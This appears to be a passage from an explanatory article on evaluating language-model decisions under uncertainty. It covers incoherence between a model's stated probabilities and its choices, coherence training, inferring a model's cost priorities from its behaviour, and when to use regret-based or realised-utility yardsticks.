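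$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1-p_T}{p_T}\,\big[u(w) - u(w-1)\big].$$

If the previous dollar had positive value, any threshold between 0 and 1 makes the right-hand side positive, so the fitted utility always rises with wealth. A threshold of 80% would imply that the next dollar is worth a quarter as much as the last. Barkan and colleagues interpret high thresholds as risk aversion, but a model could also be discounting its own overconfident estimates. The prompt may also have contributed, since it included an instruction to decline any contract the model wasn't confident about.

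### Why coherence is not enough

A later paper, *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), combines changing stakes with training. The researchers gave six small models 200 cases from 20 fields, including medicine, finance and education. They described each case in eight ways and with five pairs of costs, and asked every question twice, for a total of 16,000 prompts per model per prompting style. In one case, the model must decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if it puts the risk above 9.1%.

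When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same response. Mentioning the costs also changed the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain, although the evidence was the same. Writing out the reasoning reduced the contradictions to 5–8% of decisions for three of the larger models.

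Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to repeat the probability it had given before it saw the costs, and to choose the action this probability implied. After training with written reasoning, the same three models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions when the costs were presented in a form they had trained on. They did worse with unfamiliar forms, such as bets when they had trained on insurance and interventions.

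Training also taught models to recognise when a decision was impossible because the prompt left out a cost. Before training, they identified what was missing, if anything, in 11–43% of cases when answering directly. Afterwards, five of the six models did so in at least 93% of cases.

The training never used the actual outcomes. Yamin and colleagues say their measures "certify coherence rather than accuracy". Suppose a student's true risk of dropping out is 60%, but a model puts it at 5% and recommends doing nothing. The decision fits the model's belief, but its expected cost is 600, compared with 40 for offering support. A model that put every student's risk at 5% would be completely coherent but useless to a school.

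In Sun and colleagues' split, coherence removes the optimisation residual but doesn't change belief loss. Coherence didn't guarantee a better score on Humanity's Last Exam either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions fitted its stated confidence most often of the ten models, yet it scored lower than the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2, whose decisions fitted least often. Detecting incoherence is still useful because it shows that either the stated belief or the action is wrong, though not which one.

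### When the model's utility is unknown

All these tests state how bad each outcome would be. People who ask for advice often don't, so a model's surprising choice may reflect different priorities instead of a mistake. Economists infer priorities from choices and call them revealed preferences. A doctor who treats patients once the chance of disease reaches 20% acts as if a missed case were four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because at that threshold the expected harm from treating (0.8 × 1) equals the expected harm from not treating (0.2 × 4).

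*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to four diagnosis tasks: heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision, and the basic prompt did not mention costs. The researchers asked the model separately for the probability of the condition, then estimated the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained its choices. They used the exponential formula from Helzner's sensitivity measure, with the sensitivity fixed at 1. The method can identify only the ratios between costs, because doubling every cost has the same effect on the model's choices as doubling the sensitivity.

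The models described their own priorities poorly. The costs they said they would use predicted between 24% and 58% of their decisions, while the costs inferred from their behaviour matched 61% to 82%. The inferred costs had an advantage, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions, and a model that nearly always defers is easy to match. But these factors alone are unlikely to fully explain a gap as large as GPT-5's at minimal reasoning (24% against 82%).

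However, the inferred priorities weren't stable. Adding the model's own probability to the prompt made the models more decisive, as if the penalty for deferring had risen. GPT-5 at high reasoning then matched its newly inferred penalties in every case, compared with 75% under the basic prompt. When Yamin and colleagues told models which penalties to use, the inferred ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 25% at minimal reasoning.

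Revealed preferences also depend on the stated probabilities. If the doctor says 20% but believes 50%, the inferred ratio of 4 should be 1. Random errors of about 10% in the stated probabilities changed the median ratios in the basic condition by at most 2.5%, but that doesn't rule out a model that consistently overstates or understates its risks.

An evaluator can use the method to check whether a model's choices fit some set of priorities and how far they are from the user's. The method can't justify scoring the model by its own priorities. A patient who is far more worried about a missed diagnosis than an unnecessary test gets bad advice from a model with the opposite priorities, even if the model follows them perfectly.

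### What decides between the yardsticks

Supporters of either yardstick can accept that a good decision maximises expected utility given the evidence. They disagree about how to test whether a model has made one. The better test depends on whether the evaluator has trustworthy probabilities and how many independent outcomes are available.

| | Few independent outcomes | Many independent outcomes |
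|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy probabilities** | Use regret against the evidence-best action | Either works, but regret against the evidence-best action needs fewer problems |
| **No trustworthy probabilities** | Neither gives a reliable verdict | Use realised utility or regret in hindsight |

Probabilities are most trustworthy when the evaluator built them into the task, as in a simulator, provided the model can infer them from what it sees. In other tasks, the evaluator needs a track record to trust them. If it rains on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, an evaluator has some reason to use that forecaster's probabilities. But establishing such a record takes many outcomes, so a task with too few outcomes to grade a model usually also has too few to check the probabilities.

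DeLLMa's fruit task, with its single harvest, is in the bottom-left cell. An evaluator can still use it to find outright errors, such as GPT-4's mistake about grapes and avocados, but only by reading the model's reasoning.
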